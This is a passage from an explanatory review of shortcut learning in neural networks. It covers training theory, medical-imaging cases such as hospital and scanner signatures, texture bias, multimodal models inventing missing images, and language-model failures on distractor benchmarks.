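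Two papers extend the idea to other cases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the right answer depends on whether two yes-or-no values differ, so neither value is useful alone. It proves, only for two-layer networks, that a simpler feature competes with this rule during training and eventually suppresses it. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) similarly argues that in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learning grammatical form holds back learning meaning. Its proof assumes that the loss is much more sensitive to the part of the model that handles form, and the paper offers measurements to support this assumption.

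Puli and colleagues doubt that gradient starvation fully explains why training favours shortcuts. They point out that a key assumption of that theory does not hold in their linear example, yet the model still relies on the shortcut. They also argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and cannot explain why networks fail to learn the better feature later.

The training procedure also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the network relied less on colour when each training step used a smaller random batch of examples, and more on colour when the researchers added noise to the images. In their theory too, training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. However, the theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features.

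### Predictive and available features

The worked examples separate two properties that real data usually mix. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls them predictivity, meaning how reliably a feature indicates the answer in the training data, and availability, meaning how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The model favoured the shortcut for its predictivity in the first example and for its availability in the second.

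Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could separately vary how predictive and how available each feature was, and compared every trained model with the statistically best classifier. This comparison matters because the data can justify some use of a shortcut. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the core feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, they still relied too much on the shortcut if its signal was 64 times as strong. The bias grew with the number of layers.

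Linear models showed hardly any bias, unlike in the second worked example, because these data were noisy and had a single best weighting. If someone triples the size of a feature, a linear model can reach the same rule by giving it a third of the weight. In the worked example, countless weightings were perfect, and the one that training reached depended on its path from zero. Hermann and colleagues also derive a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features in networks with a hidden layer, but the derivation covers only very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations.

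They found the same pattern in more natural pictures. Waterbirds, a dataset often used to study shortcuts, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. When the background became a better predictor in training, accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their type fell much more than it would have for the best possible classifier. It rose again when the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour. This suggests that one can sometimes guess which feature a network will rely on from properties such as area and colour, before seeing any of the network's errors.

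### The neural tangent kernel

A more general way to compare how easily a network learns different features uses the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the network's output for x. In the second worked example it is

K(x, x′) = 9ss′ + cc′

where s and c are the signs of the shortcut and the core feature. If two inputs share both features, the kernel is 10, so training on one strongly pushes the other towards the same answer. If they share only the shortcut it is 8, and if they share only the core feature it is −8, which means that training on one pushes the other towards the opposite answer.

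The kernel for a whole dataset can be split into components. Each component is a pattern of outputs across the inputs, with an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns the pattern. If the kernel stays fixed and the loss is the squared error, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the error in a component remains after time t. If the eigenvalue of a shortcut's pattern is nine times that of the core feature's, the error in the shortcut pattern will have fallen by 61% when the error in the core pattern has fallen by 10%.

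Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this analysis to data that form clusters, most of them held together by a shortcut. They proved that for linear networks the larger clusters correspond to the components with the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps more influence after training. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a cluster with a share π of the examples gets the weight π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the spread within clusters. With a spread of 0.1, a cluster with 40% of the examples gets a weight of 0.8 and one with 10% gets 0.5. With no spread, both get 1.

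Puli and colleagues attributed shortcuts to the tendency of training to enlarge margins, and proposed loss functions that keep the margins of different examples similar. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty of this kind gives a linear network the same boundary as training with the squared error. The larger clusters still dominate that boundary, so the tendency to enlarge margins cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

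The proofs cover linear networks, and the argument about speed also assumes that the networks are infinitely wide, so that their kernel does not change during training. Lim and colleagues therefore ran tests on ResNet-18, a standard image network. On Waterbirds and a collection of celebrity portraits, labels based on the shortcut matched the leading components better than the true labels did. But the researchers inferred these shortcut labels from the network's own predictions, so the tests support the explanation but do not show that the kernel could have revealed the shortcut beforehand. There is also a theoretical obstacle to prediction, because moving a cluster's centre further out speeds up learning but can reduce the feature's final weight. A feature that a network learns quickly may therefore not be the one it ends up relying on most.

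### Where the shortcut sits in the network

A shortcut would be easier to find and remove if it occupied one layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localized this way in four image networks, each divided into six blocks of layers. The shortcuts were a faint digit in the corner of a picture, the background of a bird, and a person's gender in a task about hair colour. In the more extreme condition, the shortcut indicated the correct answer in 127 of every 128 training images. VGG-11, one of the older networks, misclassified 7.2% of clean test pictures after clean training, but 52.4% after training with a strong version of the corner digit.

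To trace the damage, the researchers trained some blocks on clean data and the others on data with the shortcut. If training the early blocks on clean data reduces the final error, those blocks would otherwise have helped to encode the shortcut. If early blocks trained with the shortcut still cause errors after the later blocks are trained on clean data, the early blocks must have lost some of the core feature.

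No single block accounted for the whole effect. In the main test with the corner digit, no block contributed more than 76.4% to encoding the shortcut. The blocks' individual contributions often added up to much more or less than 100%, so the blocks evidently interacted. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier layers mostly encode the shortcut and later layers mostly forget the core feature. This conclusion fits the results for the corner digit better than those for gender, where about 60% of the encoding occurred in the fifth of the six blocks.

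The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in the extreme condition. When only that layer was trained on clean data, most of the extra error disappeared, so the earlier layers must have kept much of the information about the core feature. This partly explains why retraining the last layer can sometimes repair a model. The forgetting was milder than in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, whose networks made no use of the photographs at all, probably in part because these networks had been trained on ImageNet before they were trained on data containing the shortcut. For changes deeper in the network, Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing the layers separately for each dataset and type of network, because the location of the shortcut varied so much between them.

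## Documented cases in image recognition and medicine

In many of the experiments on training, researchers planted the shortcut themselves. Medical images often contain shortcuts already, because hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. A model can learn to recognise the hospital and guess the disease from that.

### Chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a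 randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two hospital systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

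That last result shows that the X-rays contained the information, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. Zech and colleagues found better evidence by varying how common pneumonia was in the training data from each hospital. When it was equally common in both, the detector did about as well in Indiana as on familiar data. When it was ten times as common in one as in the other, the detector scored higher on familiar data but not in Indiana. The two versions of the training data differed only in this respect, so the detector must have gained the extra points by recognising the hospital. However, performance was significantly lower at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

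The first COVID-19 detectors had even worse data. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other people from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such detectors did almost perfectly on held-out images and much worse on images from other hospitals. Methods that highlight the influential parts of an image pointed to text markers near the edges and to the patient's position. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut if it works there too. For example, if every hospital uses portable machines for its sickest patients, a detector that recognises portable machines will do well everywhere.

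### Traces of the camera

Ordinary photographs also carry traces of the camera, its settings, and later processing such as JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. People mostly can't see the traces, but they can be correlated with what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned images from the web, for example, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

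The researchers tested separately whether an encoder contains this information and whether the information affects its answers. For the first test, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the camera or compression settings from the encoder's output. If the classifier does better than chance, the encoder contains the information, but the information may not affect which object the encoder recognises.

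To test whether information about compression was used, the researchers labelled each test picture according to the most similar pictures in a labelled collection. In one version, pictures of the same kind of object had the same compression as the test picture, and all the others had a different one. In the other version, pictures of different kinds of object shared its compression. The objects were the same in both versions, so a difference in accuracy must come from the compression.

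Encoders trained on ImageNet contained the traces and were misled by them. Both effects were stronger in encoders trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which compression was more closely linked to the labels. The link was weak in both versions, at 0.067 in the larger and 0.047 in the smaller, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

Since the two collections also differ in other ways, Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They recompressed the training pictures with 22 different settings, gave each class of object its own setting, and varied the share of pictures that received it. The larger this share, the more compression misled the trained network. When the link between class and setting was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed according to the same scheme. A developer who tested only on the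 compressed pictures would have thought the network was improving.

How well a network encoded an image's compression or camera settings did not always match how much it relied on them. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the compression settings were easiest to recover from the middle layers and harder to recover from later ones, so the network apparently picked up the information and then discarded much of it. When the settings were strongly linked to what the image showed, the later layers kept the information. In another experiment, with captioned web images, a stronger link between camera settings and topic made the encoders easier to mislead but had no clear effect on how well a classifier could recover the settings.

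The test of whether networks use these traces is deliberately extreme, because in real collections, right and wrong matches aren't sorted by compression. It shows that the traces can change an answer but doesn't measure how often they do in practice, and Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much they affect applications. The traces can also be useful, since networks that were more sensitive to them were better at detecting AI-generated pictures.

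Networks also seem to use shortcuts in photoacoustic imaging, a medical technique that uses light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which networks identified with 100% accuracy which of four devices had produced an image, although some of the devices were the same model. When the device was correlated with artery disease, the networks used it as a shortcut. The study covered only two groups of patients.

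### Cancer slides

The marks a scanner leaves on an image have nothing to do with the disease. In a tissue sample, though, a feature that appears alongside the one a model is meant to detect may itself be a sign of disease, which makes it harder to decide whether the model is wrong to use it.

Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues studied models that predict biomarkers from microscope images of tumours. A biomarker is a measurable property, such as a gene mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally need a molecular test to find it, so a prediction from a routine slide would be quicker and cheaper. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

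The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that AI models predicted some biomarkers correctly just over 80% of the time. Predictions based on tumour grade alone were right about 75% of the time. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, so doctors already have it. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, argues that a model that adds no information to the grade has merely automated a shortcut.

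The researchers also tested the models within subgroups of similar tumours. One of their examples was mutations in the gene BRAF, which often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that cells are failing to repair their DNA. In a hypothetical set of 200 tumours, 80 of the 100 with MSI have the mutation, as do 20 of the 100 without MSI. A model that can recognise only MSI has an AUC of 0.80 across all 200, counting ties as half. Within each group, however, it gives every tumour the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. The real models' accuracy also fell substantially within subgroups, for instance among high-grade breast cancers and among tumours with MSI.

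This is good evidence of reliance on other features, but not all such reliance is a mistake. If a mutation changes the tissue in a way that raises its grade, the grade is one of the mutation's effects. Comparing only tumours of the same grade then removes evidence that a sound model could have used. Whether the model needs to work without that evidence depends on its purpose. A doctor choosing a drug that targets the mutation needs to tell apart two high-grade tumours when only one has the mutation. A hospital deciding which samples to send for molecular testing first may be content with a good guess based partly on grade. The University of Warwick lists this kind of sorting among the reasonable uses.

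### Texture and shape

Texture is even more clearly a property of an object than grade is of a tumour, yet a network that relies on it can still make mistakes. The cat with an elephant's skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), an earlier paper by Geirhos and other colleagues. They first tried silhouettes and outline drawings, and networks did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have failed because drawings were unfamiliar, regardless of whether they relied on texture.

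The researchers therefore made more natural-looking pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the network AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 17.2% for VGG-16. In a similar test, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* put the surface of one object on the silhouette of another. The network VGG-19 named the silhouette correctly in only 5 of 40 cases. It seemed to depend more on shape for man-made objects and more on texture for animals, so knowing that it generally relied on texture was not enough to predict every mistake.

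Such percentages also don't measure how well a network recognises either feature. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* argues that they measure only shape relative to texture. A network that became worse at recognising textures would look more shape-based even if it recognised shapes no better.

This makes a difference to how one reads newer results. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five leading networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. When only the outer contour showed the shape, the networks were right about the shape in 35% of trials and about the texture in 27%. They no longer preferred texture, but they were still bad at recognising shape. People whom the researchers asked to go by shape were right in 87% of trials. (The networks received no such instruction,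 but even their two figures together come to less than 87%.)

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the broadest comparison in iScience in 2026. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, from the German news agency dpa-AFX, they tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes, some showed a texture without an outline, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape. No network fully matched the human pattern of successes and failures, and the networks did consistently worse than people on pictures that could be recognized only by their overall shape.

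In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with little crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks gave answers like "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "window screen" for a cat or a butterfly. These answers are understandable because the pictures are full of crosses, but they are wrong if the task is to name the object. Networks trained on images together with text were more like people overall, though they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) reports He's conclusion that current models do not entirely resemble people.

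Today's systems can recognise at least some silhouettes. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) shows the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear, both of which AI tools recognised. Two pictures are weak evidence, but there is also some evidence that more training helps. In a study described by Temple University (2025), children aged three to five outperformed the best vision models, except those with more visual experience than a person could ever get.

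Convolutional networks build up their answer from small patches of the picture. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that those which do this in a single forward pass will keep preferring texture until their design changes, and doubts that data will solve the problem. If this is right, the persistence premise holds for these networks, but not necessarily for others.

### Answers without an image

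A model that accepts both text and images can also use the wording of a question as a shortcut. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about pictures that were not attached. On average, the models described a picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time, instead of saying that it was missing. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. With no image attached, Gemini-3-Pro reported the number of a Texas licence plate, counted exactly 98 people in a crowd and diagnosed a stroke from a supposed brain scan.

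The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without attaching an image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall and included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. A line in the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which could happen in practice if an upload failed. The models detected a missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding the same line largely removed the difference.

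When a model invents a missing image, that doesn't show which rule it uses when an image is present. To investigate this, Asadi and colleagues ran four models with and without the images on six benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. One benchmark, MMMU-Pro, had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still got 829 of its 1,730 questions right without seeing an image.

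The 70–80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing is right half the time, so a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing. The paper also says that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but its own counts contradict this. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 points.

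The clearest demonstration of a shortcut used a small language model that could not process images. Researchers trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it did better than all the leading models that could look at the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and answer options evidently contained many clues to the correct answers. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 similar questions, so the result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about their skill.

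Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. The table gives the three models' accuracy, with images, on each full benchmark and on the remaining questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (general) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
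| MedXpertQA-MM (medical) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

Scores fall sharply on the medical and microscopy benchmarks, but the method exaggerates the drop. It removes lucky guesses along with questions that can be answered from the text, and it keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing on MicroVQA's five-option questions. A model may also have used the image to answer many of the removed questions, even though the text was enough. As with the camera traces, the presence of a usable cue does not prove that the model relies on it when a better one is available.

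Asadi and colleagues accept this, and say they do not claim that models never use images. Asadi told Live Science, in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, that the models are very good at interpreting them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines the harder case, in which an image is present. It compares a model's answers with and without the image, and tests whether the model's internal activity can be used to identify which answers depended on the text. But the comparison is only indirect evidence, because a model can reach the same answer from the text alone as from the image.

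### How researchers found these cases

Most of these shortcuts came from how people assembled the data. Mount Sinai contributed far more pneumonia cases than the NIH, developers combined two collections of X-rays, and question writers gave away answers in their wording. As with the stars and moons, researchers had to separate the features to detect the flaw. They did this by testing on data from another hospital, comparing tumours of the same grade or removing the picture.

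The researchers also chose cases where they had reason to expect trouble. Zech and colleagues used data from hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, and the New York team designed its pictures to isolate shape. Testing more than 200 networks makes it unlikely that the result depends on a few odd ones, but it doesn't measure how often those networks misidentify ordinary photographs. Publication adds another bias, since a team that looks for a scanner's signature and finds no effect has a less interesting paper to write. Nastl and Hardt's comparison, which didn't select for striking failures, found much less trouble, with non-causal features helping prediction on new groups too.

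On the other hand, undiscovered shortcuts don't get published, and the watermark on the horse photographs could easily have gone unnoticed. We therefore can't infer from the published cases whether shortcuts are common or rare. To estimate how common they are, researchers would have to test a random sample of the models in use and choose the tests before seeing any results.

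## Documented cases in language models

Researchers found the same flaw in tests of language years before Asadi and colleagues found that questions about images gave away their answers. In natural language inference, a popular test in the 2010s, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The task should require the premise, but *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that on six of ten datasets, a classifier given only the hypotheses did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Word choice and grammar were among the likely clues. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports that such a classifier scored 69.17% on SNLI, one of the best-known datasets, where random guessing would score about 33%.

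This proves that the clues are there, but not that a model given both sentences uses them. The same limit applied to the X-rays from which the hospital could be identified.

### HANS

To test whether a model relies on a suspected rule, a tester needs sentence pairs for which that rule gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judge a hypothesis to follow from a premise whenever the premise contains all its words. This rule correctly accepts "The actor paid the judge" after "The judge was paid by the actor", but it also accepts it after "The actor was paid by the judge". A narrower rule accepts a hypothesis only if it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and another only if it is a complete phrase or clause in the premise. The latter would wrongly accept "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

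The training data favored such rules. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right 89% of the time when it applied. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked. A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut, which is to predict a contradiction whenever the hypothesis drops a negation from the premise.

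McCoy and colleagues then generated 30,000 test pairs, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). The rules gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, were almost always right in the first half. In the second half their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a low overall score would be, because a model that was merely confused by the odd sentences should have made mistakes in both halves.

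Even so, the rule did not predict every answer. BERT was right in 39% of cases like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply that the actor saw the doctor. It was never right when the test swapped the two people, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The result means less for one of the other models, which had no information about word order and so could not have told such sentences apart.

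BERT trained in the usual way still relies on word overlap. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 84.61% on MNLI but 9.53% on the HANS pairs in which word overlap is misleading. Training it against automatically discovered shortcuts raised its score on those pairs to 54.34%, though the score varied widely between training runs.

Larger models did better, at least when given worked examples. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested three Llama 3.1 models and three Mistral models on HANS and four other inference tests. On nearly all the tests, the models did poorly without examples, but one example improved their accuracy considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Some of the errors made without examples therefore probably came from not recognising the task. Overall accuracy on HANS doesn't show whether the remaining errors came from word overlap, because it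 combines the two halves of the test. Some apparent errors may not be errors. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI answers from the largest Llama model that were marked wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one.

### Irrelevant sentences in school arithmetic

Another kind of test adds an irrelevant fact to each question and counts how many more answers the model gets wrong. A lower score is harder to interpret here. The model may have a shortcut, such as using every number in the question, which works as long as textbook problems contain only what is needed. Or the extra text may disrupt the model in some more general way. The wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations, because a shortcut should lead to particular mistakes.

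Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and made about 40 versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. They named the altered set GSM-IC. OpenAI's Codex model, working step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems, but this is a strict measure. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

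Codex was right 80.7% of the time when the irrelevant sentence was off topic, but 63.1% when it was on topic. It also did worse when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. Maria spends $48 a year on soap. With one style of prompt, the model used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960. With another, it didn't use the ten months, but it left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and answered $96. The $960 answer fits the shortcut, while the $96 answer looks more like distraction.

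Many of the errors also did not recur on every attempt. When Shi and colleagues ran Codex 20 times on each problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 attempts was right. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8% without repeated attempts.

A later test looks more like evidence of a shortcut. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of math problems containing remarks that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185. *GSM-Symbolic*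 reports that models often turned such remarks into operations, for instance multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. All the models tested did worse on GSM-NoOp. Phi-3-mini's score fell by over 65%, and even the score of o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, fell significantly. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the useless remark generally did not restore its score.

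A rule that converts statements into arithmetic operations would explain the errors on the kiwi problem well. The models may instead have assumed, as a pupil might, that the detail about the small kiwis was there for a reason. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and even some adults worse at solving problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude more generally that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They based this partly on another test, in which accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed that test and found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 20 models. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed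 to rely purely on learned patterns. This criticism applies to the test with changed names and numbers, not to the kiwi result.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated artificial problems in which they could precisely control the irrelevant facts. These facts affected which steps the models chose and made their arithmetic less accurate. A shortcut for choosing facts could explain the effect on steps but not the loss of arithmetic accuracy. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

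### Sentence patterns

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model can learn to answer questions from their grammatical patterns. They call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?", for example, consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. If most questions with this template are about geography, a model could learn to give a geographical answer based mostly on the template rather than the words.

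The test compares five wordings of a question. The exact version uses the wording from training, and the synonym version keeps its pattern and meaning ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?"). The antonym version keeps the pattern but not the meaning ("Where is Paris undefined?"), and the disfluent version fills the pattern with random words ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?"). The paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the pattern ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?"). A model that understands the question should do well on the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions and have no particular reason to answer "France" to the antonym and disfluent versions.

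To control what the models learned, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples. The examples were facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, such as which country a city is in or which genre a book belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The researchers then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern (within the domain) and in the pattern of a different kind of fact (across domains), for example by asking about a country in the pattern for genres. The table shows the share of correct answers within and across domains for the instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

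| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The models did about as well with antonyms as with synonyms when the question followed a familiar pattern, but much worse when the pattern belonged to another kind of fact. Larger models handled paraphrases within a domain better, but their performance still dropped across domains. So the models relied on the familiar form of the question.

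However, the models can't have relied on the pattern alone, because the disfluent versions keep it too, and within the domain the models got at most 24% of those right. The comparison across domains is also hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral wording, along the lines of "X has a fundamental association with Y", so that the words would not reveal the domain, which left the pattern as the only sign of which fact the question was about. If a model has learned that a certain pattern always asks for a genre, "France" is no longer clearly the best answer when the same pattern is used to ask what Paris is associated with. Some of the drop may therefore come from a sensible reading of an ambiguous question.

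The results for models as released are weaker and more mixed. On Sentiment140, a set of short texts to classify as positive, negative or neutral, accuracy on the synonym versions fell from 0.85 within the domain to 0.48 across domains for OLMo-2-7B, from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both cases. On a set of inference problems, GPT-4o scored much higher with antonyms (0.89) than with synonyms (0.44), even within the domain, which is hard to explain by any of the proposed rules.

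For these models, Shaib and colleagues did not know exactly which patterns had appeared with which tasks in training. They counted a pattern as within the domain if the model answered the exact version correctly, and as across domains if it did not. This guarantees part of the gap between the two groups' scores, because a model that finds one wording of a question difficult will often have trouble with a close synonym, whether or not it uses grammar as a shortcut. Many of the scores are simple fractions, such as 0.33, 0.67 and 0.83, which suggests that they come from few examples. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that this reliance on patterns can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

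### A graduate economics exam

Many of the models in these tests are now old, and school arithmetic is easy for their successors. *Wrong and More Confident* tested 38 language models in mid-2026 on 60 graduate problems in microeconomics, each with a single correct answer. Each problem had a version with a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, and a version without one. The passage was typically 37 words long, in a problem of about 226 words. Each model answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, which gave 45,402 usable responses in total.

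Accuracy was 58.7% without the red herring and 12.3 percentage points lower with it. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the red herring, by up to 27.3 points, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by only 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not noticeably reduce the drop caused by the red herring.

One might expect reasoning models to notice that the passage is irrelevant. The paper concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the losses were similar:

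| Type of model | Models | Without red herring | With red herring | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

The differences between the losses are not statistically significant, but the paper says this doesn't show that the types are alike. Reasoning models had more correct answers to lose, and they lost 17% of them, compared with 31% for models with no reasoning mode. On this measure, reasoning may have helped somewhat, although only five models had no reasoning mode.

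The evidence about confidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a separate request, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10. On average they rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.071). The red herring also lowered scores more on problems that a model had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. This is partly because the models had never solved 42% of the problems in the hardest quarter, so those scores could not fall. When the analysis left out problems that a model rarely solved, the link with the difficulty rating weakened and was no longer clearly significant.

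With the red herring, the models' written reasoning was wrong more often, but their final answers followed from that reasoning about as often as before. This suggests that the passage led them to a wrong method, not just to careless slips. A shortcut would be expected to produce the same mistake repeatedly, and models with no reasoning mode did repeat the same answer more consistently when the red herring was present. Reasoning models, however, changed their answers slightly more often. The experiment did not compare the red herrings with equally long passages that were obviously irrelevant, so it can't separate the effect of a misleading idea from that of extra text.

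### Random and misleading text

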